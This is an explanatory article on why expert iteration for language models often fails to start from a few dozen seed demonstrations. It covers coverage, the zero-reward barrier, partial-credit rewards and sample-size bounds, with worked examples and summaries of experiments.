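# Why expert iteration fails to bootstrap from a few dozen seed examples

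## How expert iteration works and what a seed is

Expert iteration trains a language model on its own correct answers. The model attempts a large set of problems, a program checks the attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model on those that pass, meaning they continue its training on them. The improved model then attempts the problems again. The method appeals to researchers because experts need a long time to write worked solutions, whereas problems with known final answers, or programming tasks with tests, are often easy to collect. Most users still begin with a few worked solutions, called the seed, and expect the loop to produce the rest. With a seed of a few dozen examples, the loop often never gets going, or accuracy rises once and then stops improving. Yet some loops have started from ten examples, or from none, so the size of the seed alone does not determine whether the loop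 works.

### The loop

The name "expert iteration" comes from game play. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The network (the "apprentice") proposed moves quickly, and a slow tree search (the "expert") looked ahead from the same positions and found better ones. The apprentice learned to imitate the expert and then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger.

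In 2022, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues) and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues) applied the idea to language models. In the simplest version, developers sample answers and discard the wrong ones instead of using tree search. The remaining answers serve as the expert because they are better than the model's raw output. The method is still used, for example in *Compile to Compress* (2026), which applies it to a model that proves theorems.

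The loop needs a pretrained model, a problem pool (the problems the model will attempt), and a verifier, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker. The pretrained model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), so it gives some probability to any text as an answer. Developers often add seed demonstrations, which are worked solutions from outside the loop. They either put these in the prompt before each problem or use them for an initial round of fine-tuning.

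A round is one pass through sampling, checking and fine-tuning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran such rounds on Google's PaLM 2 models with a pool of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, about 240,000 attempts in all. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the key. Attempts that pass are candidates for training, and their share of all attempts is the acceptance rate.
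3. Easy problems yield many more correct solutions than hard ones, so the developers keep at most ten per problem. These are the round's accepted examples.
4. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make each accepted solution more probable, given its problem.
5. The fine-tuned model returns to step 1 with the same pool.

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts some solutions with bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that works out 9 × 5 as 50 but still ends on the correct answer, 45. Such an accepted solution is a false positive, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model the error along with the rest of the solution.

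Step 4 leaves open which model to fine-tune. Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both fine-tune the original pretrained model in every round and use the latest model only to generate the data. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains a model to shorten formal proofs, fine-tunes the latest model instead. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new problems. When Singh and colleagues tried both options on programming tasks, the two did about equally well on the benchmark they had trained for, but starting from the original model did substantially better on a different programming test.

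Retraining preserves only the gains that the accepted examples capture. One remedy is to pool the examples from all rounds. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, do this and also continue training from the latest model. Uesato and colleagues pooled only when they started from a model already fine-tuned on thousands of human solutions. When they started from a prompt with five demonstrations, the early rounds contained too many reasoning errors to be worth keeping. A loop with a small seed may therefore have to discard its early examples, when it has the least data.

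### The objective, and what happens to failed attempts

Let $x_i$ be problem $i$ of $N$, let $z$ be an attempt (the reasoning and the answer together), and let $p_\theta(z \mid x_i)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes that attempt. The reward $R(x_i, z)$ is an indicator: 1 if the verifier passes the attempt, 0 if it does not. Expert iteration tries to raise the expected reward,

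$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z} p_\theta(z \mid x_i)\, R(x_i, z).$$

The inner sum is the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ passes, so $J/N$ is the model's average accuracy on the pool. To improve it, training needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest. Only $p_\theta$ depends on the weights, and $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, which gives

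$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z} p_\theta(z \mid x_i)\, R(x_i, z)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x_i).$$

Nobody can sum over all possible texts. Sampling $K$ attempts $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{iK}$ at each problem gives an estimate:

$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x_i, z_{ik})\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z_{ik} \mid x_i).$$

A failed attempt has $R = 0$, so its term is zero, whether the attempt was nonsense or went wrong only in the last line. The remaining terms are the gradients of the log-probability of the accepted attempts, which supervised fine-tuning also follows. Zelikman and colleagues made this argument for STaR, and Corrêa and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on valid attempts alone has the same update direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 0 or 1. The match is exact only at the start of a round,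 because after the first step the weights have changed but the data still come from the old model.

If no attempt at any problem passes, every term is zero and training has nothing to learn from. This state is the zero-reward barrier.

Two measures describe how close a model is to solving a problem. Pass@1 is the chance $p$ that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is, $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@32 of about 0.28 on it. Benchmarks report the average over problems. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, an estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Using $c/n$ as $p$ in the first formula underestimates pass@k on average.

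A model may solve far more problems when it gets many attempts at each than when it gets one. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems whose answer is a single integer. Single sampled attempts were right 42.5% of the time, but with 64 attempts the model solved 98 of 100 test problems. Expert iteration uses this gap by training the model to usually give the correct solutions it now finds only occasionally. How much the model can improve depends on its coverage, the probability it already assigns to correct solutions.

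### Methods that resemble it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), uses the same kind of verifier but updates the model continually. *ReSyn* (2026) describes it as lowering the probability of incorrect solutions as well as raising the probability of correct ones. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group's average, so a failed attempt gets a negative score when others in the group succeed. If every attempt fails, every score is zero, so the zero-reward barrier stops GRPO too.

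Studies disagree about how much training on failed attempts helps. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems and found little difference between training on correct attempts alone and GRPO, which also uses failures. Training on correct attempts alone averaged 52.3% on three benchmarks, or 56.1% with a correction for data from a slightly older model, and GRPO averaged 56.3%. Chaudhry used 100 problems and found a larger gap. One round of fine-tuning on correct attempts raised accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6%, which is within the margin of error, while GRPO reached 78.8% with the same number of sampled attempts. But GRPO also drew fresh attempts from the current model 300 times. On a 73-problem subset, resampling over three rounds of fine-tuning closed about 30% of the gap. The two studies also differ in model and task,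 but they give no reason to expect a method that discards failures to do well on a small pool.

Distillation fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, so it can supply solutions that the weaker model would rarely sample. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a distilled model's pass@k was consistently higher than its base model's, and contrasts this with RLVR. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) instead prompted GPT-3 with 175 hand-written tasks to generate about 52,000 new instructions with answers. They filtered these by length, repetition and similarity, but did not check that the answers were correct.

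### Three quantities called the seed

Wang and colleagues call their 175 tasks a seed. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has 53,125 "seed questions" in mathematics, which are problems without solutions. In *ProofOptimizer* the "seed proofs" of a round are the shortened proofs that the previous round produced. A statement that some loop started from so many seed examples can therefore refer to any of three numbers:

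- D, the number of seed demonstrations supplied from outside before the first round.
- N, the number of problems in the pool.
- A, the number of accepted examples in a given round.

The developers fix D and N in advance. The loop produces A, which changes from round to round. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish N from A in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, where a round draws $n$ questions and a random number $n_t$ of answers survives the filter. With $K$ attempts per problem, A averages $N \times K$ times the acceptance rate, before any cap or removal of duplicates.

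These numbers vary widely between real loops. Zelikman and colleagues had D = 10 and N = 9,741 for their test on commonsense questions. Chaudhry's single round had D = 0, N = 100 and A = 7,961. A was so much larger than N because the model made 192 attempts at each problem. Only 595 of the accepted examples came from the 34 hard problems, so even a large set of accepted examples can come mostly from problems the model could already solve.

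Suppose a team has 40 worked solutions to algebra problems, and a model with some of them in its prompt solves any new algebra problem in 5% of attempts. If the team also has 10,000 further problems with an answer key, then D = 40 and N = 10,000. Eight attempts at each problem give about 4,000 accepted examples (A), spread over some 3,400 different problems. If the team has only the original 40 problems, then N = 40, and at the same success rate eight attempts at each give about 16 accepted examples on 13 or 14 problems. Making 2,000 attempts at each problem would raise A to 4,000 again, but with about a hundred solutions to each of the same 40 problems. In both cases the team could truthfully report that it began with 40 examples, but only in the first can the demonstrations do no more than get the model to an occasional correct answer, because the variety comes from the large pool of problems.

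### What counts as bootstrapping

A loop bootstraps if accuracy on held-out problems keeps rising over several rounds, beyond what the seed demonstrations achieved alone. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires each round to build on the one before, and excludes one-off refinements. To test whether a loop bootstraps, developers first measure the model's accuracy with only the D demonstrations, either in the prompt or after fine-tuning. After each round, they test the model again on problems that are in neither the demonstrations nor the pool, and compare its accuracy with the previous round and the starting point. They also repeat the whole run, because accuracy can rise by luck in a single run.

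How much a round of training appears to help can depend heavily on the test. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs, predicted their output, and then trained on the true output of programs it had got wrong at least once. (This is not strictly expert iteration, because the correct answers came from running the programs.) The first exam consisted of 889 items that the model had failed when Schröder selected them. On that exam, the first round raised the number of correct answers from 12 to between 92 and 131 in four parallel runs. On a fresh exam chosen without regard to the model's failures, the first round raised average accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, and the next two rounds raised it to 13.8% and then 16.7%.

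Schröder also trained the original model in a single round on the same amount of data, and it reached 14.6%. The remaining 2.1 points of improvement were too few to show that the repetition itself had helped. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison for expert iteration proper. Three rounds on MATH gave 41.9%, and one round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. Corrêa and colleagues report that their model more than doubled the number of planning tasks it solved within five rounds, but they counted this on the tasks that supplied the training data, so the figure does not meet the held-out standard.

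Loops fail to meet the definition in three ways. Some never start because too few attempts, or none, pass in the first round. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies this problem on a path-finding puzzle where existing methods fail, a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten. Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar failure with GPT-2, which was too weak to bootstrap even on addition.

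Other loops improve once and then stall. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. Zelikman and colleagues traced the stall to the objective, because a model that trains only on problems it has solved stops improving when it solves no new ones.

In the third kind of failure, accuracy declines. Singh and colleagues saw this on a set of introductory programming problems, where test accuracy fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. They suspected overfitting to a small pool of 2,342 problems.

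## The model must sometimes produce a correct answer

In the first round of expert iteration, the starting model must solve some problems before the method has improved it. Whether it does depends on how likely it is to produce a correct solution, how many problems it attempts and how many times it attempts each one. Seed demonstrations help here only by making correct solutions more likely.

### Coverage

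Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, give an exact definition of coverage. Suppose each problem $x$ has one correct worked solution, $y^*_x$. The starting model, which they call the reference model and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, has sequence-level coverage with parameter $C$ if

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*_x \mid x) \ge \frac{1}{C} \quad \text{for every problem } x.$$

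With $C = 100$, the model writes the correct solution to any problem at least once in a hundred attempts on average. A smaller $C$ means better coverage.

The definition concerns the whole solution, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This probability therefore falls quickly as the number of steps grows. A model that gets each step right 63% of the time completes a ten-step solution about once in 100 attempts, and a twenty-step solution about once in 10,000.

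Rajaraman and colleagues also work out how much sampling and how many problems a procedure much like one round of expert iteration needs. The model needs about $C$ attempts per problem to produce even one correct solution, so the amount of sampling grows in proportion to $C$. The number of problems needed grows only with the logarithm of $C$. Poor coverage therefore mainly increases computing time, which a developer can manage when $C$ is 100 but not when $C$ is a trillion. A more general version of the result allows for a small share of problems that the model has no realistic chance of solving, which real pools usually contain.

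Developers cannot measure $C$ directly, because they would need to know the correct solution and its probability for every problem. They can measure the chance $p$ that an attempt passes the verifier. This is at least $1/C$ but may be much larger, because $p$ counts every text the verifier accepts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses blindly passes a quarter of the time, even if it never writes a sound argument. A model can therefore have a high acceptance rate but poor coverage of correct reasoning, especially where answers are easy to guess.

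### How many problems a round solves

Suppose every attempt at every problem passes with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the model solves a given problem at least once is then its pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$. Adding this up over the $N$ problems in the pool gives

$$\text{expected problems solved} = N\left(1 - (1-p)^k\right).$$

The round yields nothing at all if all $Nk$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{Nk}$. Some worked cases:

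| Problems $N$ | Attempts at each, $k$ | Pass probability $p$ | Expected problems solved | Chance that none is solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.01 | 394 | practically zero |
| 40 | 4 | 0.3 | 30 | practically zero |
| 40 | 100 | 0.01 | 25 | practically zero |

With 40 problems, four attempts at each, and a 1% pass probability, one run in five ends its first round with no training data, and a typical run trains on solutions to one or two problems. With 10,000 problems and four attempts at each, the same model has solutions to nearly 400 to learn from. Having only 40 problems makes the loop fail only when the pass probability is also low. A model that passes 30% of the time solves about 30 of the 40 problems with the same 160 attempts.

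While $kp$ is small, the expected number of solved problems is close to $Nkp$, so doubling the number of problems, the attempts per problem or the pass probability roughly doubles it. As $kp$ grows, extra attempts go increasingly to problems the model has already solved. Solving all 40 problems with 95% confidence at $p = 0.01$ would take about 660 attempts at each, or more than 26,000 in all, and the round would still produce solutions to only those 40 problems.

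For most real pools, assuming one common $p$ leads to an overestimate of how many problems the model will solve. If problem $i$ has its own pass probability $p_i$, the expected number solved with $k$ attempts at each is the sum of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over the pool. Suppose two of 40 problems have a pass probability of 20% and the other 38 have zero, so the average is 1%. With four attempts at each problem, the model solves 1.2 problems on average, compared with 1.6 if every problem had a 1% pass probability. With 100 attempts at each, it solves only two, compared with 25. The average acceptance rate is the same for both pools, so developers need to count the different problems solved as well as the accepted examples.

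Developers should also be careful about concluding that $p$ is zero. If $n$ attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is about $3/n$, so after 160 failures $p$ could still be nearly 2%. A language model normally gives every text some probability, however tiny, so the zero-reward barrier usually arises because $p$ is small compared with one over the number of attempts developers can run, rather than because a correct answer is impossible.

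### Experiments that set the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly manipulated the starting probability of a correct answer. They used RLVR rather than expert iteration, but with a pass/fail reward, the model needs a successful attempt before it can learn from either method. In their main task, which was deliberately artificial, the model had to produce the exact line about a box of chocolates from *Forrest Gump*. They estimated the line's probability from 10,000 samples before and after training.

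They made three versions of each of four models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. The first was the unmodified model. To raise the probability of the line, they fine-tuned a second version on a mixture of 20% target line and 80% other film dialogue, which kept the model from forgetting everything else. To suppress the line, they trained a third version away from it until none of the samples contained it. They then trained all versions using reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. An output without the line earned 0, and an output with it earned 1 minus a deduction for extra text. In further runs, they replaced this with a graded reward, described below.

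| Model and version | Before training | After pass/fail reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, raised | 7.96% | 92.5% | above 90% |

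Every suppressed version stayed at 0.00%. The 7-billion-parameter model, which began at about 3.5%, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then converged quickly. Clay and colleagues write that the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which began at about 0.5%, "failed entirely" under the pass/fail reward, and its training reward did stay flat. But in their final evaluation, 10.0% of the model's samples contained the line, about twenty times the starting rate. "Failed to converge" would be a fairer description, and the result does not support a sharp threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%.

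These two models also differ in size and generation, so starting probability is not the only possible explanation for the gap. Comparing two versions of Qwen3-8B removes those differences. The unmodified model never produced the line and never learned it, while the version with a raised probability of producing it learned it perfectly under the same reward. Qwen3-8B was also the largest of the four models, so a large model will not necessarily produce a particular target even occasionally.

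The graded reward was based on Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The distance was divided by the length of the longer text and subtracted from 1, so a partly correct line received partial credit. This reward raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate from about 0.5% to 48.8%. For models that already produced the line often, the graded reward could be slightly worse than the pass/fail one, probably because a near miss scored almost as high as the exact text. It did not help the unmodified Qwen3-8B.

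Clay and colleagues repeated the test on a single problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers $(x, y)$ between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both are zero for $(0,0)$, so the answer is $51 + 67 - 1 = 117$.

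A 32-billion-parameter model acted as a judge and assigned the graded reward for this problem. It checked for five milestones: a correct algebraic approach, the right relations between $x$ and $y$, correct use of the bounds, a correct count for one factor, and the subtraction of the double-counted pair. Later milestones were worth more than earlier ones, so that training would not stall at a partial score. Reaching all five scored 0.6, as did the near-miss answer 118. Only the correct answer, 117, scored 1. Repetitive reasoning or omitting the required answer format lowered the score.

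The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 samples. Training with the pass/fail reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with the graded reward raised it to 92.2%. A version fine-tuned beforehand on the correct answer started at 26.6% and reached about 86% under either reward. The suppressed version's solve rate stayed at 0.00%, but under the graded reward its average score rose to about 0.6, the most a solution can earn without the right final answer. It had apparently relearned the derivation without producing the answer, 117.

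The coverage needed differed between the two tasks. A starting rate of 3.5% was enough for the film line under the pass/fail reward, but 3.9% was not enough for the AIME problem. On 128 samples, the rise to 10.2% is an increase from 5 correct answers to about 13, which is close to what chance could produce. In both tasks, the model was also trained and tested on the same target. The results therefore show that a reward for partial progress can make a rare behaviour common, but not whether the model would then solve other problems, which bootstrapping requires.

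### Does no coverage mean no learning?

People often argue from low coverage straight to the conclusion that a model cannot learn. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model gives correct solutions so little probability that none of its attempts passes.
2. The reward separates only passing from failing, so all the attempts score the same.
3. Attempts that all score the same give training no useful direction.
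4. Nothing else raises the probability of a correct solution.

If all four are true, the model does not learn. Each of them can be false, though, and developers control some of them.

Whether no attempt passes depends on the sampling budget as much as on the model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how far a cleverer algorithm could reduce that budget. They define a coverage coefficient,

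$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the largest factor by which the best attainable model $\pi^*$ raises the probability of any response above its value in the starting model. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw before a good one turns up by chance. They prove that any algorithm that reaches the model only by sampling from it needs at least on the order of

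$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

samples in the worst case. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. (With a strong penalty the best attainable model stays close to the starting one, so there is less to find.)

An earlier method, XPO, which deliberately favours novel responses, needs few verifier calls even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to carry out its optimization efficiently. So for the linear models that Foster and colleagues study, learning with low coverage is possible in principle, but finding a response worth checking takes a great deal of computation. Expert iteration does not favour novel responses. It samples responses until a correct one turns up, so it needs many attempts when coverage is low.

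The premise about the reward is the easiest to change. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, compare a reward for the complete answer with a process reward, which checks the answer after each token. The difference is like that between two ways of cracking a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief may need ten billion tries. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a hundred tries are enough.

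Their theorems have this form, again for simplified linear models. If the starting model gives the correct answer probability $\alpha$, the number of reward queries needed to learn from complete-answer rewards grows with $1/\alpha$. On problems where the starting model does hardly better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, regardless of the pretraining algorithm. With process rewards, it grows only linearly with length. In their simulations, correct answers that started with a likelihood near zero stayed there under complete-answer rewards but became more likely under process rewards.

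In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in a real language model and tested it on new problems. Their task came from Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a programming language of their own, so that the language could not have been in any model's pretraining data. For each puzzle, the program had to accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

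Sun and colleagues first trained with a pass/fail reward and made no progress. They then rewarded each program for the share of its tests that it passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward, starting from a checkpoint of that run. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply. The final model solved all 100 held-out puzzles.

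The barrier was real in this experiment, since plain pass/fail training failed from the original model and succeeded only after the warm-up. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even a full-pass rate of 0.01% would produce about 35 correct programs over 450 steps. The warm-up probably worked by raising the model from almost no correct programs to a few, which was enough for pass/fail training to improve it further. Partial credit alone would not have been enough, because the model stopped improving while almost all of its programs were still wrong.

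Partial scores are easy to get in programming, because a program can pass some of its unit tests and fail others. Mathematics has no ready-made partial score, but a worked solution can serve as a marking guide. *ExpRL* (2026) has a judge model score attempts against the reference solution. Training on these scores raised pass@k on held-out competition problems before any pass/fail training began, most clearly on recent AIME problems and on HMMT, another student competition. The judge's scores for unfinished solutions were noisy but broadly tracked whether the attempt would succeed.

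With partial credit, a model no longer needs to produce occasional complete solutions, but it must still make occasional progress so that the reward can distinguish one failed attempt from another. Some methods that reward individual steps estimate a step's value by continuing from it and counting correct endings. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* points out that if no continuation succeeds, these rewards are all zero too. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, the unmodified Qwen3-8B received partial credit for resemblance to the film line and still learned nothing, perhaps because none of its outputs came close enough for the differences in score to guide learning.

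Expert iteration discards failed attempts, but reinforcement learning can learn from them by scoring attempts against a baseline, such as the group average in GRPO, and making the failed ones less probable. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies this near a threshold below which the reward drops to zero. In one set of experiments, performance repeatedly fell below the threshold without a baseline, and did so much less often with one. But a baseline gives no systematic direction for recovery once informative attempts have effectively disappeared. Making one wrong answer less probable moves its probability to other answers, nearly all of which are also wrong.

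The remaining premise is that nothing else raises the probability of a correct answer. But training on problems the model can solve may make it better at those it cannot, and in the graph-search study, adding easier problems started a stalled run. Showing the model how to solve the problems can also raise the probability.

The argument therefore holds when the reward is pass/fail, no attempt on the pool passes, and there is no outside help. A standard expert iteration loop is in this position when its starting model is too weak. The argument does not hold for reinforcement learning in general. Expert iteration cannot simply add partial credit by accepting the best failed attempts, because that would train the model to write solutions known to be wrong.

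### What seed demonstrations can add

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer together with a proof that convinces a verifier, which almost never accepts a wrong answer. The model's Verifiability is the rate at which the verifier accepts its proofs. Their reinforcement learning algorithm samples an answer and a proof from the current model and updates the weights only if the verifier accepts. The starting model's Verifiability must therefore be "bounded away from 0", meaning above some fixed positive level, so that accepted proofs turn up often enough to learn from.

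To obtain such a model, they propose Transcript Learning, which trains the model on demonstrations of successful proofs. The model then succeeds some of the time, and training on the verifier's feedback increases how often it succeeds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based largely on failed training runs, similarly recommends fine-tuning on demonstrations first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

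$p$ is the product of two probabilities: that the model takes a suitable approach and writes its answer in the form the verifier expects, and that it then carries out the approach correctly. A model that can solve equations may still score badly because it answers in one line or doesn't mark its final answer. Forty demonstrations can plausibly fix these problems.

Suppose the demonstrations raise the chance of a suitable approach from 5% to 90%. If the model carries the approach through correctly 20% of the time, $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.18, and four attempts at each of 40 problems solve about 22 of them, up from 1.6. If the model lacks the skill and carries the approach through correctly only once in 10,000 times, $p$ also grows by a factor of 18, but only from 0.000005 to 0.00009. Even with 10,000 problems, a round of 40,000 attempts would then yield fewer than four accepted examples, and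 the loop would hardly start.

Forty demonstrations can sometimes teach the missing skill if it is narrow enough. When Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the film line, the line's probability rose from 0.00% to 42.8%, and training with the pass/fail reward then raised it to 100%. But in that case the model only had to reproduce the answer it was shown. A seed set for expert iteration has to raise the probability of correct solutions to problems it does not contain, so the model must infer a general procedure from the examples.

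Rajaraman and colleagues state a bound on how many examples that takes. Consider a set of candidate models that each write one fixed solution per problem, one of which is always right. To reach an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ by imitating randomly chosen demonstrations, a learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

of them, leaving out logarithmic factors. The number $d$ measures how varied the candidates are, and it is at most the base-2 logarithm of how many there are. In the worst case no method that imitates randomly chosen demonstrations does substantially better, although a learner that can choose which problems a teacher demonstrates may need far fewer.

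Suppose pretraining has narrowed the plausible procedures for a task to 16. Then $d$ is at most 4, and reaching an error rate of 10% takes on the order of 40 demonstrations. With a million plausible procedures, $d$ can be as high as 20, and the same error rate takes on the order of 200. These numbers are unreliable as forecasts because of the constants in the bound, and a loop needs only an occasional success to start, not 90% accuracy. But the comparison explains why the same seed can be ample for one model and nearly useless for another. The demonstrations only have to pick out one procedure if pretraining has left a few candidates, whereas they have to supply most of the information if the skill is absent.

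An experiment by Amit and colleagues gives an idea of how much is required when a model starts with nothing. They trained a small, 6.3-million-parameter transformer from scratch to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000 and to prove the answer correct by giving two more integers. For 12 and 18, the greatest common divisor is 6, and the proof is −1 and 1, because $-1 \times 12 + 1 \times 18 = 6$. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6.

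The model was trained on about a million demonstrations, going through them about a hundred times. It then gave the correct divisor for 98.8% of new pairs but a valid proof for only 60.3%. When the demonstrations also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the two integers, the model gave a valid proof for 96.7%.

Amit and colleagues did not look for the minimum number of demonstrations needed for reinforcement learning to work, and it may well be far below a million. A pretrained language model can already do some arithmetic, so it should need even fewer. But writing out the steps improved results without requiring more problems. A team with only 40 demonstrations may therefore gain more from writing out every step than from adding a few more abbreviated solutions.

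## How many accepted examples a round needs

Expert iteration can start once a few attempts pass, but training on only 15 accepted examples in a round may teach the model very little or even make it worse. Liu and colleagues derived a guarantee that links the number of accepted examples to the model's accuracy after a round. They then ran expert iteration on real models with different numbers of questions.

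### The guarantee for one round

In their analysis, each round draws $n$ new questions and the model answers each one once. The verifier keeps the correct answers, so the training pairs follow a filtered distribution:

$$D'(q,a) = \frac{p_0(q)\,\pi(a \mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is correct}]}{Z}$$

Here $p_0(q)$ is the chance of drawing question $q$, $\pi(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $a$, and $Z$ is the acceptance rate over all questions. Filtering removes wrong answers but also changes the mix of questions. If answers pass 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, nine in ten accepted examples come from the easy half.

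With unlimited accepted examples, and a model able to reproduce this distribution exactly, a single round would bring accuracy to 100%, because the model would learn to give only correct answers. Real loops come nowhere near that, so Liu and colleagues analyse what happens with a limited number of examples. They assume that fine-tuning picks one model from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates, and that this set includes the ideal model that reproduces the filtered answers. Let $A$ be the number of accepted examples and $\alpha_{\min}$ the pass probability of the hardest question. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy after the round satisfies

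$$V_{\text{new}} \ge 1 - \frac{Z}{\alpha_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{A}}.$$

The proof compares the trained model with the ideal model, which never gives a wrong answer. The trained model's error on a question therefore cannot exceed the distance between the two models' answer distributions. A standard result for this kind of training bounds the average squared distance by $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/A$, and taking the square root gives the $1/\sqrt{A}$ factor. The factor $Z/\alpha_{\min}$ corrects for the shortage of hard questions among the accepted examples. It equals 5 in the case above, where the pass rates are 90% and 10%.

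Because of the square root, halving the error term takes four times as many accepted examples. Suppose $|\Pi| = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and all questions are equally hard, so that the factor in front is 1. The error term is then 17% with 660 accepted examples, 35% with 165 and 70% with 40. With fewer than 20, it exceeds 100%, so the formula gives no guarantee.

### How one round feeds the next

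A more accurate model gets more of its answers accepted, which gives the next round more to train on. Liu and colleagues describe this feedback with a map $F$. If the accuracy before a round is $x$, the accuracy afterwards is, with high probability, at least

$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{a}{c\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{x - b/\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}, \quad b = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta')}.$$

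With probability at least $1 - \delta'$, the number of accepted examples is at least $n(x - b/\sqrt{n})$. The constants $c$ and $\gamma$ replace the hardest question's pass probability. At most a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions may have a pass probability below $c$ times the average.

For example, $|\Pi| = 1{,}000$, $\delta = \delta' = 0.05$, $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$ give $a \approx 4.45$ and $b \approx 1.22$. With 1,000 questions per round and a starting accuracy of 20%, the feedback raises the guaranteed accuracy to 30%, then 45%, then 56%. At those accuracies, accepted examples would grow from 200 to about 300 and then 450. The guarantee levels off at 64% because a round cannot accept more than its 1,000 questions. With a starting accuracy of 10%, $F$ is negative after one round and there is no guarantee.

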